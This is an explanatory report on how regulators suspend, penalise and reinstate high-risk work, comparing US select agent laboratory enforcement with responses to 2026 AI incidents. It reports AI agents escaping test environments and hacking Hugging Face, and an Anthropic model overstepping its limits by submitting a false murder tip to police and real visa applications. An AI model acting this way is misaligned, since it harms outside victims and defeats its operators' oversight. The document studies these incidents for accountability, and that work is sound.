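# Enforcement after serious safety incidents at high-risk laboratories and AI developers: suspension, penalties and resumption

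## What regulators do after a serious safety incident

Enforcement after a safety incident covers a public authority's efforts to stop dangerous work, investigate, punish breaches of the rules and decide when work may resume. On 30 June 2007 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, ordered a laboratory at Texas A&M University to stop all work on select agents, the pathogens and toxins that only registered bodies may hold, while it investigated reports of infected staff. A spokesman said the agency had never issued such a broad order, according to CIDRAP News' *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007). In July 2026 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves, using software tools) that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No regulator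 ordered OpenAI to stop anything. In December the European Commission had still "only sent requests for information", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. California's attorney general was by then suing OpenAI and asking a judge to order changes at the company, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

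The CDC could suspend Texas A&M's registration, but OpenAI needed no licence to train or test its models. Most of the difficulty in the AI cases arises because there was no licence for an agency to withdraw.

### The steps of a response

A complete response has eight steps: notice, making the hazard safe, suspension, investigation, penalty, repair, verification and resumption. The steps rarely follow that sequence strictly. An investigation often begins before the suspension order and continues after it, and regulators can impose a penalty while repairs are under way.

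Under the US rule for select agents, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Notification of theft, loss, or release*, whoever discovers a theft or loss must immediately alert the regulator and the police, even if the material later turns up. Governments learned of the 2026 AI incidents less formally. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) cites Commission officials as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had each briefed them before going public. The victim may also be the first to know. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without being able to name the attacker, and that OpenAI identified the agents as its own five days later.

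Whoever holds the hazard has to make it safe, because an outside inspector does not know which freezer or server matters. *Incident response*, a rule in the eCFR (the US government's online text of its regulations), therefore requires registered laboratories to keep a written plan for theft, loss and release, based on a risk assessment of the particular site. Making a pathogen safe mostly means locking things up, but the response to the Hugging Face breach was more complicated. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents had obtained credentials for Hugging Face's cloud systems and code repositories and had downloaded source code, so halting the agents at OpenAI dealt with only part of the problem.

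A suspension is a temporary stop that an authority orders. In the US, the Federal Select Agent Program, run jointly by the CDC and the Department of Agriculture, regulates these laboratories. Its *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* sets out a scale of measures. A full suspension applies to the whole institution and "is not voluntary", though the laboratory may keep storing its agents securely. A milder order can be limited to a single pathogen, one scientist's work or one room. Revocation, which permanently withdraws the registration, is for holders who cannot or will not meet the rules.

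A pause is a stop that a laboratory or developer imposes on itself and can end itself. It may look identical to a suspension from outside, since work stops in both cases, but they differ in who decides when it restarts. They can also occur together. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) explains that the company disabled them for every customer to be sure of complying. This was a suspension for foreign users but, strictly, the company's own choice for American users.

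An investigation depends heavily on whether the authority can require answers. The Federal Select Agent Program treats refusing to let inspectors see a site or copy its records as a serious breach in itself, and an unjustified refusal is grounds for suspension. After the Hugging Face breach, most of the questions came in letters, which only request answers. Fifteen US states jointly demanded information, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026), and members of a Senate subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. California went further in October and served an investigative subpoena, a formal legal demand for evidence, according to International Business Times UK's article on the later lawsuit, *California Sues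 OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

The penalty is usually a civil fine, which requires no criminal conviction. The parties often agree on the amount in a settlement, in which the accused organization may admit nothing. Under the select agent rules, the officials who stop the work refer the case to the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services or to the Department of Agriculture's enforcement service, rather than setting the fine themselves. They refer suspected crimes to the FBI.

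A suspended institution must repair its faults and have the repairs verified before it can resume work. A laboratory with many faults may agree to a corrective action plan, a dated list of repairs, and must then send the regulator progress reports. CIDRAP News' *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007) reported that the CDC kept the university's suspension in force until it had corrected the faults. The university had expected clearance by the end of that year, but the following year its press office was still "waiting for feedback" from the agency, according to Katsnelson's *Still no bioterror work at Texas A&M*. Verification takes additional time, so an institution that plans only for the repairs will misjudge its restart date. OpenAI also announced repairs after the breach, including stronger controls on agents and more isolated test environments, according to the Los Angeles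 Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Independent verification would require someone other than OpenAI to check that these repairs work.

Regulators can lift restrictions in stages. The US government again allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations four days before it lifted its order entirely, according to the dates in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

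### What enforcement is for

A regulator who takes these steps may be trying to prevent further harm, punish, deter others, learn what happened or restore public trust. These aims require different evidence and have different timelines. Prevention cannot wait for proof of fault. For example, the Federal Select Agent Program suspends a laboratory for "imminent danger", whoever is to blame. Punishment requires proof that somebody broke a rule. Deterrence targets laboratories and companies that have not yet had an incident, and it works only if they expect a penalty to outweigh what they save by skimping on safety.

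Developers can learn from each other's incidents only if someone is willing to publish a candid account of what went wrong. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that "some early signals" could have prompted an earlier response. Metz and Stone trace those signals to late May, when an internal team noticed that models under test had reached the open internet. Other developers can use that admission, but trust requires an independent check as well as candour.

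These aims can conflict, most clearly over reporting. The Federal Select Agent Program lists a release that infects a worker as a ground for suspension, and it refers every suspension to the offices that seek civil penalties. A laboratory director who promptly reports an infection may therefore halt the whole institution's select agent work and open a penalty case against it. Failing to report has no consequences unless someone finds out. AVMA's *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M* (2007) reports that the CDC did not learn of a February 2006 exposure at the university until April 2007, after a watchdog group had made inquiries.

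The same incentive exists in AI. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to International Business Times UK, and he then cited 80 known incidents when he announced his suit. Another developer might well conclude that it is safer to record fewer incidents. Nobody can readily count how many incidents go unreported for this reason, since the regulator has no record of them. Dropping penalties would be a poor solution, because a company that faces no penalty for its failures has less reason to prevent them. Punishing concealment much more heavily than the incident itself is more promising, but it requires a regulator that can detect concealment.

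### What there is to stop

A select agent laboratory is registered to possess, use or transfer agents on the official list. The regulations implement a 2002 statute, and eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005) gives the current list, which includes Ebola virus, ricin and the plague bacterium. Each registered body must designate a Responsible Official with the authority to ensure compliance, and a principal investigator directs each project. A regulator can therefore specify quite precisely what must stop and who must ensure that it does. The list changes. In August 2026, neither the CDC's own list nor the one it shares with the Department of Agriculture included *Brucella*, the bacterium in the first Texas A&M case.

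A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Its work falls into stages that a regulator could stop one at a time:

- Training produces the model. Computers adjust its internal numerical settings, using large amounts of text and other data and, later on, practice tasks.
- Internal use is everything the company does with a model on its own premises or servers, including safety tests and the use of agents by its own engineers.
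- Public release gives outsiders access, either through a service that the company can switch off or by publishing the model's files, which nobody can recall.

A regulator's order may miss the danger if it applies to the wrong stage of development or use. The Hugging Face breach was a control incident, meaning that AI agents took significant uninstructed actions that compromised the limits their operator had set. It happened during internal use. A model that OpenAI had not released carried out most of the breach, Metz and Stone report, and the company had switched off its usual safeguards for the test. An order to withdraw OpenAI's public products would not have stopped that test.

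The law also treats the stages differently. The EU's AI Act exempts some research, and some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official takes a wider view in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing but that they do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. On that reading, the regulator's power begins at about the point when containment fails. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) suggests that the regulator might be able to act earlier, because Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks from development itself.

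### Where the power to act comes from

Regulators have the most direct power over organisations that they register or license. Under the regulation that FindLaw reproduces, the health secretary may suspend a select agent registration if the holder does not meet the rules or if public health and safety require it. The holder must then immediately stop using the agents, secure them and follow instructions on what to do with them. The eCFR text for plant pathogens imposes the same duties. Regulators also inspect registered laboratories before anything goes wrong, so they already know a good deal about a laboratory when an incident occurs there. The Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025, taking 19 business days on average.

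The AI Act and California's SB 53 both impose duties on companies that need no licence. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of yearly sales for developers of general-purpose models. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls SB 53 the first US law to regulate frontier developers. A regulator that can fine a company for breaching a duty can't necessarily halt its work, so each statute needs to be checked for that power.

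A government that funds research can attach safety conditions and withhold payment when a laboratory breaks them. This matters a great deal to universities but much less to the large AI companies, which raise money from private investors. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that California attracted $366 billion in venture capital for the AI industry in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic.

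Export control lets a government restrict who may receive a technology. The Commerce Department used it against Anthropic in a letter on 12 June 2026, and a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the letter came from the department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of such controls (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The order took effect quickly, which shows that a government can act fast without a licensing system. But it restricted access by users' nationality, although the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. In *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, Gold (2026) saw the episode as a sign that the United States had no consistent framework for regulating AI.

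To obtain an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, an authority must first persuade a judge. California is seeking one against OpenAI under its unfair competition law and the law of public nuisance, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The order would require the company to install monitoring systems and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). An injunction could therefore cover internal testing, which the export order was not designed to do. But going to court causes delay. The state filed four months after the breach and still had to prove its allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

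The remaining option is a voluntary promise, which works only as long as the company keeps it. OpenAI held back the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model in June 2026 at the government's request, CNA reports, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to "the government picking the customers". Some promises become legally binding. California's attorney general signed a binding agreement with OpenAI in 2025, when he cleared the company's restructuring. The agreement included an internal committee to review the safety of each model, according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), from the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, which relies here on reporting by Politico. A regulator with no licence to suspend would benefit from looking for such an agreement early, because it may contain safety commitments that no statute does.

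## Finding out what happened: reports, deadlines and evidence

A regulator cannot use any of these powers until it learns of an incident, and the organisation responsible is often the only one that knows. The CDC learned of one Texas A&M exposure more than a year late. A pathogen release can also come to light when an infected worker falls ill and sees a doctor, but the victims of an AI agent may notice nothing. On 18 July 2026 an Anthropic model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up in spam, and the police did not know about it until the company told them on 7 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

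### Triggers and deadlines

The US select agent regulations specify what laboratories must report and when. California's SB 53 already applies to AI developers, and New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the EU, developers of general-purpose models can sign a voluntary code of practice, which gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Rules | What the laboratory or developer must report | Deadline |
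|---|---|---|
| US select agent regulations | Theft or loss of an agent; a release that exposes a worker or gets past the primary containment barriers | Immediately on discovery, then a written form within 7 days |
| SB 53 (California) | Death or injury from loss of control of a frontier model, or from theft of or tampering with its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
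| RAISE Act (New York) | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours from learning of the incident |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days from learning that the model was involved |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days, counted the same way |
| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days, counted the same way |
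| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days, counted the same way |

Weights are the numerical settings that make up a trained model. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

These rules differ most in what triggers a report. A laboratory must report a missing vial whether or not anyone has caught the disease. Under SB 53, a developer must report losing control of a model as a loss-of-control incident only if someone dies or is injured. The deception trigger requires no injury, but it is narrow. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and happened during a test, so it is hard to fit into California's definition. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* reached the same conclusion about the state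 laws and added that Congress had passed no law defining an incident or how to report one.

The EU code is a closer match, because a serious cybersecurity breach is enough by itself. Since a first report will contain little detail, the code also requires developers to send updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The select agent rules similarly require an immediate alert followed by a form. Reporting in stages is sensible, because a company that must explain everything in its first report has a reason to delay it.

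### When it happened, when it was detected, when it was reported

All these deadlines start when the organisation learns of the incident, so a long time can pass before they begin, as Anthropic's disclosures of October 2026 show. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, uses the Philadelphia case to distinguish three clocks, which start when an incident happens, when the developer detects it and when the developer reports it.

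The tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which was inventing example tasks and performing them on randomly chosen web pages. On the police site, it claimed to remember seeing someone who matched a description. In the visa case, Hoefer writes, a practice copy of a government form failed to load, and the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It did this once in May and 19 times in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports a State Department official as saying that the department had processed none of the applications and that nobody had hacked its systems.

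The police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) gives exact dates for the tip. Only the months of the visa applications are public, so the intervals below are ranges.

| Incident | Happened | Detected | Reported to the body affected | Time undetected | Time from detection to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False homicide tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 days | 9 days |
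| First visa application | May | Late September | 8 October | About 4 to 5 months | About 1 to 2½ weeks |
| 19 further applications | August | Late September | 8 October | About 3 to 9 weeks | About 1 to 2½ weeks |

The Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to detect it and another nine to report it, so a law requiring immediate reporting would have informed the police only nine days sooner. Reporting within nine days would have met California's 15-day limit but missed New York's 72-hour limit, though it isn't clear that either law covered the incident, because nobody was hurt.

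A regulator that wants to shorten the 72 days needs a different kind of rule, such as a duty to review the logs of every test within a fixed number of days. If the only deadline runs from discovery, a company that seldom checks its logs will rarely trigger it. Legislators could deal with this by running the deadline from when a competent developer would have noticed the incident.

Even the date of detection is open to dispute. An engineer may see odd network traffic weeks before anyone concludes that an agent caused it. Lawmakers pressed Anthropic on this point in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress. The letter concerned an earlier set of incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests. The lawmakers asked whether anyone at Anthropic or at Irregular, an outside firm involved in the tests, had noticed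 anything unusual before 23 July, whether anyone had collected network logs, and whose job it was to read them. They wrote that they had asked the first question in August and had not received an answer. An investigator should ask all three questions early, because the answers show whether the company could not have known or had the evidence and did not look at it.

Comparisons between companies need the same care. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by a security executive, compares the 72 days in Philadelphia with the 84 days OpenAI took to notify Australia of a breach. But the Philadelphia figure covers only the time to detection. Notification there came after 81 days, almost the same as OpenAI's 84.

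### The White House demand for immediate disclosure

The federal government responded to Anthropic's disclosures on 9 October through the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had set up five days earlier. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other leaders are the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the head of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary.

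Their statement, which Curi and colleagues published in full, told AI companies to immediately disclose incidents involving their models and to remedy any harm, a process it said "is not optional". It told Anthropic to be open with the public and the bodies affected, and to offer help to any Americans harmed. The task force also warned all companies that it would not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs.

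Curi and colleagues point out that the statement did not explain what would happen to a company that failed to comply. The statement also gave no deadline beyond "immediately", did not specify whether the clock starts at the incident or at its discovery, and set no minimum size of incident. It cited no statute and referred instead to a memorandum of understanding, the voluntary accord that the leading developers had signed with Trump in September. A company that ignored the statement would risk the government's displeasure, and perhaps an FTC case under existing consumer law, but it would not be breaking a reporting law.

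The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology, so recommendations are due in mid-February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Michael's job is to create a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

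Two days later Clayton cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), so the statement of 9 October had presumably not made reporting mandatory. In mid-November Michael was still working on reporting protocols with the companies.

iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that by early December the companies had promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. They also want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to judge whether they are keeping to the accord. Outside auditors might find incidents that a company has missed, but under the accord the companies choose the auditors and assemble the committee themselves. None of these commitments gives the government a right to be told about incidents.

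### Control incidents and near-misses

The day after the task force's first meeting, the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). This guidance is much more precise about what an incident is. Its ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

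The agencies count an event as a control incident only if it involves "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's limits. These limits can be explicit or implicit, and they include any measures for human oversight. The incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. For example, if an agent tried to reach an outside server and a firewall happened to block it, the developer would probably have a near-miss to record.

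Under the federal definition, a cybersecurity incident is an event that affects a computer system or information. In a control incident, the AI system causes the problem. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers. But an agent that makes unauthorised payments, moves machinery or contacts strangers may cause a control incident without any break-in. Existing duties to report cyberattacks can miss these cases.

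"Uninstructed" also excludes actions caused by prompt injection, in which attackers hide commands in text that a model will read. These actions look similar to uninstructed ones from outside, but the agencies treat them as instructed because someone other than the operator directed them. Investigators therefore have to establish early whether an outsider was steering the agent. If so, they need to look for an attacker, and the case belongs with ordinary cybersecurity.

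Hoefer considers the visa applications a good match for the definition, since the operator had confined the model to a practice form and it used the real one. The homicide tip is harder to classify. Anthropic's instructions prohibited purchases, logins, opening new accounts, giving out personal details and any destructive submission, but they did not rule out submitting forms. The company could argue that the model broke no explicit rule and was roughly following its instructions to perform tasks on web pages. The word "implicit" in the definition counters that argument. An operator does not need to write down that a model should not lie to the police about a murder, and a reporting rule limited to written instructions would give companies a reason to write fewer of them.

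It is less clear whether a tip that went to spam is "significant". The agencies tell each developer to adopt its own severity scale but leave a common one to future work. Until then, two companies could classify the same event differently, and a regulator comparing their totals would learn little about which is safer. Counts already vary widely. According to the TechRadar article, four large developers disclosed roughly 30 accounts between July and October, while the article's author counts more than 80 incidents.

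### What to secure first

Investigators of an AI incident have to protect evidence that the company's own response may destroy. The natural reaction to a rogue agent is to shut it down, wipe the machines and rebuild them from a clean copy. The agencies recommend much of this, along with single-use infrastructure, which a company discards after each run. These steps destroy the evidence unless someone copies the records first. Further training also changes the model, so the version that misbehaved may no longer exist a few weeks later.

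According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance asks developers to preserve:

- the model's weights and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies saved during training;
- the test environment, with its network logs;
- time-stamped logs, protected against tampering, that show each step the agent took, the tools it used and the reasoning it wrote down;
- actions that the agent attempted and the system refused.

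Refused actions are easy to overlook, but they can show that an agent was trying to get out long before it succeeded. Logs matter more here than in an ordinary computer investigation because a model can respond to the same situation in different ways. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop made this point when discussing how hard it is to reproduce an AI incident. If the developer kept no log, running the model again may not show what it did the first time.

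Once the material is safe, the developer reconstructs the sequence of events. The agencies want people to verify the key facts. If a model helps with the analysis, they also want a model from a different family to check it, presumably because a related model could share the agent's faults. The developer should also find out whether similar agents took part or got past the same controls.

Investigators next look for the root cause, which is often partly human. In Philadelphia the model invented a witness, but Anthropic had also let it operate on live websites with instructions that did not mention forms. The company ended that automated test and added a validation step for future ones. An investigator would want to know whether the new step catches any harmful submission or only the kind that has already occurred. The findings go into an after-action report, the document a regulator will most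 want to read.

The developer holds all of this evidence. The TechRadar author, whose company sells security services, argues that the guidance neglects the victims, who are not its intended readers. The criticism is a little unfair, since the agencies tell developers to notify victims and share timelines and transcripts with them. But he is right that the victim's own logs are valuable, because an agent cannot write or alter them unless it has also broken into the system that holds them. A regulator should ask for these logs as soon as it can identify the victims. Many organisations routinely delete old logs, so a victim that first hears of an incident after 81 days may have nothing left to compare with the developer's account.

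An authority should use its first letter to list the records the company must preserve, and only then ask for an explanation. Writing the list takes almost no effort, and a company that later deletes those records will find it hard to claim it didn't know it had to keep them.

### Should candid reports be shielded?

A good after-action report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer observes that such a report would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. The National Law Review article, written by lawyers, points out that the federal guidance does not mention legal privilege, the rule that keeps certain communications with lawyers confidential. The article advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to preserve that protection. If all companies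 do so, the most informative documents may never reach a regulator.

This is the main argument for shielding reports. According to Hoefer's summary, *Improving frontier AI incident reporting regimes*, a paper from the think tank GovAI, recommends extending reporting to near-misses and finding ways to encourage early and candid reports. The argument is strongest for near-misses because they have no victims who might complain, so a regulator will hear of one only if the company volunteers the information.

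In November the Super Intelligence Force moved towards this view, a marked change of tone from the warning of 9 October. Its officials urged federal agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report. An unnamed official said the agencies' existing standards for taking action might discourage companies from sharing important information.

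The offer may do little to reassure a company's lawyers. It was a recommendation to federal agencies, so it does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and California had its own case against OpenAI. The Justice Department had meanwhile announced a task force to organise its civil and criminal enforcement over AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The task force is mainly concerned with misuse by foreign states and criminals, but it will also draft guidance on how prosecutors should evaluate companies' compliance measures.

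There is a serious case against shielding. A broad shield might have stopped California's attorney general from using what OpenAI had told him about its losses of control. It could also let companies escape penalties for bad incidents by hurrying to report them, while the victims, who had no say, would bear the losses. Clayton's own position in October was that a company is responsible if its product hacks somebody else's website, which is hard to reconcile with a year of reduced liability.

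Much of this disagreement comes from confusing two kinds of protection. A legislature can bar anyone from using a report as evidence against the company that wrote it. A regulator can then still prove its case from logs and witnesses, if it has the power to obtain them. Or the legislature can shield the company from any penalty for the incident, which gives up deterrence. SB 53 offers less protection than either. It exempts incident reports from California's public records law, which keeps them from journalists and competitors but does not stop the attorney general from using them.

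Near-misses and serious incidents also call for different treatment. NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish information sharing, a continuous exchange meant for learning, from incident reporting, a formal notice to an authority. Near-misses fit information sharing, and the public gives up little by fully protecting what is shared, because no harm has been done. For serious incidents, it seems wiser to protect only the report, and to withdraw that protection if the report is late or omits something important.

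Protecting incident reports has a practical weakness. A regulator that reads a protected report will know which logs to ask for, and the company will then argue that the logs are protected too, because the regulator would not have looked for them otherwise. Any statute that protects reports has to settle this in advance. The safest rule is that investigators may still obtain and use records that existed before the report was written, however they learned of them.

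## Suspending a laboratory: the select agent procedure and the Texas A&M case

A full investigation takes months, but a regulator has to decide much sooner whether the work can continue. The Federal Select Agent Program has a graded scale for this decision. In 2007, it ordered Texas A&M to stop part of its select agent work and then, within ten weeks, all of it.

### The scale of responses

Inspectors class each breach as low, moderate or serious. In the Federal Select Agent Program's examples, a copying error in an inventory is low, failing to follow the procedure for putting on protective clothing is moderate, and keeping an agent in an unregistered room is serious. Inspectors can class a small breach higher if it keeps recurring. The laboratory receives a report of the findings within 30 days, or within 10 for some serious breaches. In 2025 the program met its target of 30 business days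 for 88% of reports, although a lapse in government funding restricted its work for 43 days.

| Response | When the program uses it | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection report with findings | Any breach | Continues while the laboratory corrects the breach |
| Increased monitoring | Repeated breaches, or signs that the institution is struggling to comply | Continues, possibly with extra inspections |
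| Corrective action plan | Several breaches that point to a systemic failure | Continues, with progress reports |
| Immediate action order | A danger that stopping or changing one activity would remove | Stops for one agent, one scientist or one room, or continues in a different way |
| Full suspension | Imminent danger to health or security | Stops throughout the institution, apart from secure storage |
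| Revocation | The institution cannot or will not comply, or cannot even store agents safely | Ends permanently |

A laboratory with systemic faults receives a letter giving it an "opportunity to show cause", a chance to explain why the Federal Select Agent Program should not take stronger action. It has 30 days from receiving the inspection report to correct every breach. If it needs longer, it can propose a corrective action plan. The program calls these plans voluntary, but a laboratory that declines one and misses the 30-day deadline faces suspension or revocation, according to the program's annual report for 2024. A laboratory that agrees to a plan but does not follow it also risks suspension.

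The plans can last for years, and one that began in 2020 was still running in 2024. That may be reasonable if the repairs include building work and nobody is in imminent danger. But an institution with a systemic failure can then go on handling select agents for more than three years before it has corrected everything.

An immediate action order suits a fault that the program can isolate, typically a safety cabinet that no longer contains airborne material, a broken autoclave (a machine that sterilises waste with steam) or a high-containment room without inward airflow. The choice between this order and a full suspension depends largely on how far the fault extends. If one principal investigator handles agents in an unregistered room, the guidance suggests an immediate action order. If several do, it suggests suspending the whole institution, presumably because several scientists are unlikely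 to make the same mistake under competent management. If an institution has no Responsible Official, the program also suspends it until the program approves a new one.

The program revokes a registration if it cannot trust the laboratory even to store select agents, or if the registration is false, for example because it lists an address where there is no laboratory.

The Federal Select Agent Program can refer a laboratory for a civil penalty alongside several of these steps. Its policy is to refer every full suspension, but practice has been less consistent. The program's report for 2021 records two full suspensions and no referrals, though the current wording of the policy may be more recent than those cases. In 2024 the program suspended nobody but referred one institution for breaching the inventory and record-keeping rules. Referrals have ranged from zero to seven a year since 2015,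 so a laboratory director cannot easily predict whether a suspension will also lead to a fine.

### Legal grounds and appeals

The program's legal power is wider than its scale suggests. The select agent regulations are in 42 CFR Part 73 for agents that threaten human health and 9 CFR Part 121 for those that threaten animals. Section 8 of each allows the government to suspend a registration holder when the holder fails to meet the rules, when there is a threat to public health and safety, or when the law bars the holder from handling select agents. The program's guidance sets "imminent danger" as the threshold, but the regulations do not require it. An official defending a suspension can therefore rely on a missing record or an untrained employee, which is much easier to prove than danger.

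A suspended laboratory has 30 calendar days to appeal in writing and must state the facts it relies on. The appeal goes to the health secretary or the Department of Agriculture, which jointly run the program. All select agent work remains stopped during the appeal. This prevents a dangerous laboratory from using an appeal to stay open, but it also keeps a wrongly suspended laboratory idle while the responsible department reviews its own decision.

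### Two suspension orders from 2021

Judicial Watch, a conservative legal group, used a freedom of information request to obtain two suspension letters from early 2021. The government had blacked out the laboratories' names. Samuel Edwin of the CDC and Jacek Taniewski of the Department of Agriculture, who ran the two halves of the program, signed both letters.

Edwin and Taniewski (2021), in *Suspension of Registration*, told one laboratory on 19 February that it had breached seven sections of the regulations, including those on security, biosafety, training and records. Inspectors had visited from 19 to 22 January, so the order came four weeks after the inspection ended. The letter referred the laboratory to its inspection report for the required repairs and exempted diagnostic work that met the separate rules for testing samples. A regulator that stops research may still want to let a laboratory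 identify a disease in a patient or a herd.

The other letter, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Suspension of Registration* (2021), dated 11 March, is more detailed and would make a good template. It contains:

- an order to stop all activities with select agents immediately, except for counting them;
- an order to store the stock securely, with a week to confirm in the program's online system that the work had stopped and the stock was secure;
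- the sections breached, with the incidents that showed each breach;
- five conditions for restoring the registration;
- a deadline of 11 August for meeting them, with a warning that failure could lead to revocation and the transfer or destruction of the stock;
- the procedure for an appeal.

The conditions were a count of every vial, updated inventory procedures, better quarterly checks that the contents of each container matched the records, training for all approved staff and closer involvement by the Responsible Official. An outsider can check most of these fairly easily. "Greater oversight" by the Responsible Official is harder to verify, and a laboratory could satisfy that condition on paper without changing much. The program reserved the right to inspect the site before restoring the registration but did not commit to doing so.

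The letter reports no infection or theft. The laboratory had reported mismatches between its vials and its records in January 2019, October and November 2020, and January 2021. Each time, the Responsible Official had confirmed in writing that staff had been retrained. The program concluded that the training was not working. Its decision seems reasonable, since a laboratory that doesn't know how many vials it has can't tell whether someone has stolen one. The history suggests that the program tolerates a first honest report but becomes less tolerant when the promised fix repeatedly fails.

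The Federal Select Agent Program's report for 2021 describes two full suspensions that closely match these letters. The laboratory with the inventory problems corrected them and regained its registration before the end of the year. The other, which had failed to comply with several rules, withdrew from the program. According to the program's report for 2023, a withdrawing institution must prove that it has destroyed its agents or transferred them to another registered body. It must apply again to resume. Withdrawal removes the hazard without requiring the institution to fix the problems that led to its suspension.

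### How often the program suspends laboratories

Full suspensions are rare. The figures below come from the program's reports for 2021 and 2024 and from its summaries for 2019, 2020, 2022 and 2023.

| Year | Institutions under full or partial suspension | New full suspensions | Institutions on a corrective action plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2020 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2021 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
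| 2022 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2023 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2024 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The new suspension in 2019 was of USAMRIID, the US Army's infectious disease laboratory. The program also revoked one company's registration in 2023. These numbers are small for a regulator that had 230 registered institutions and carried out 196 inspections in 2024.

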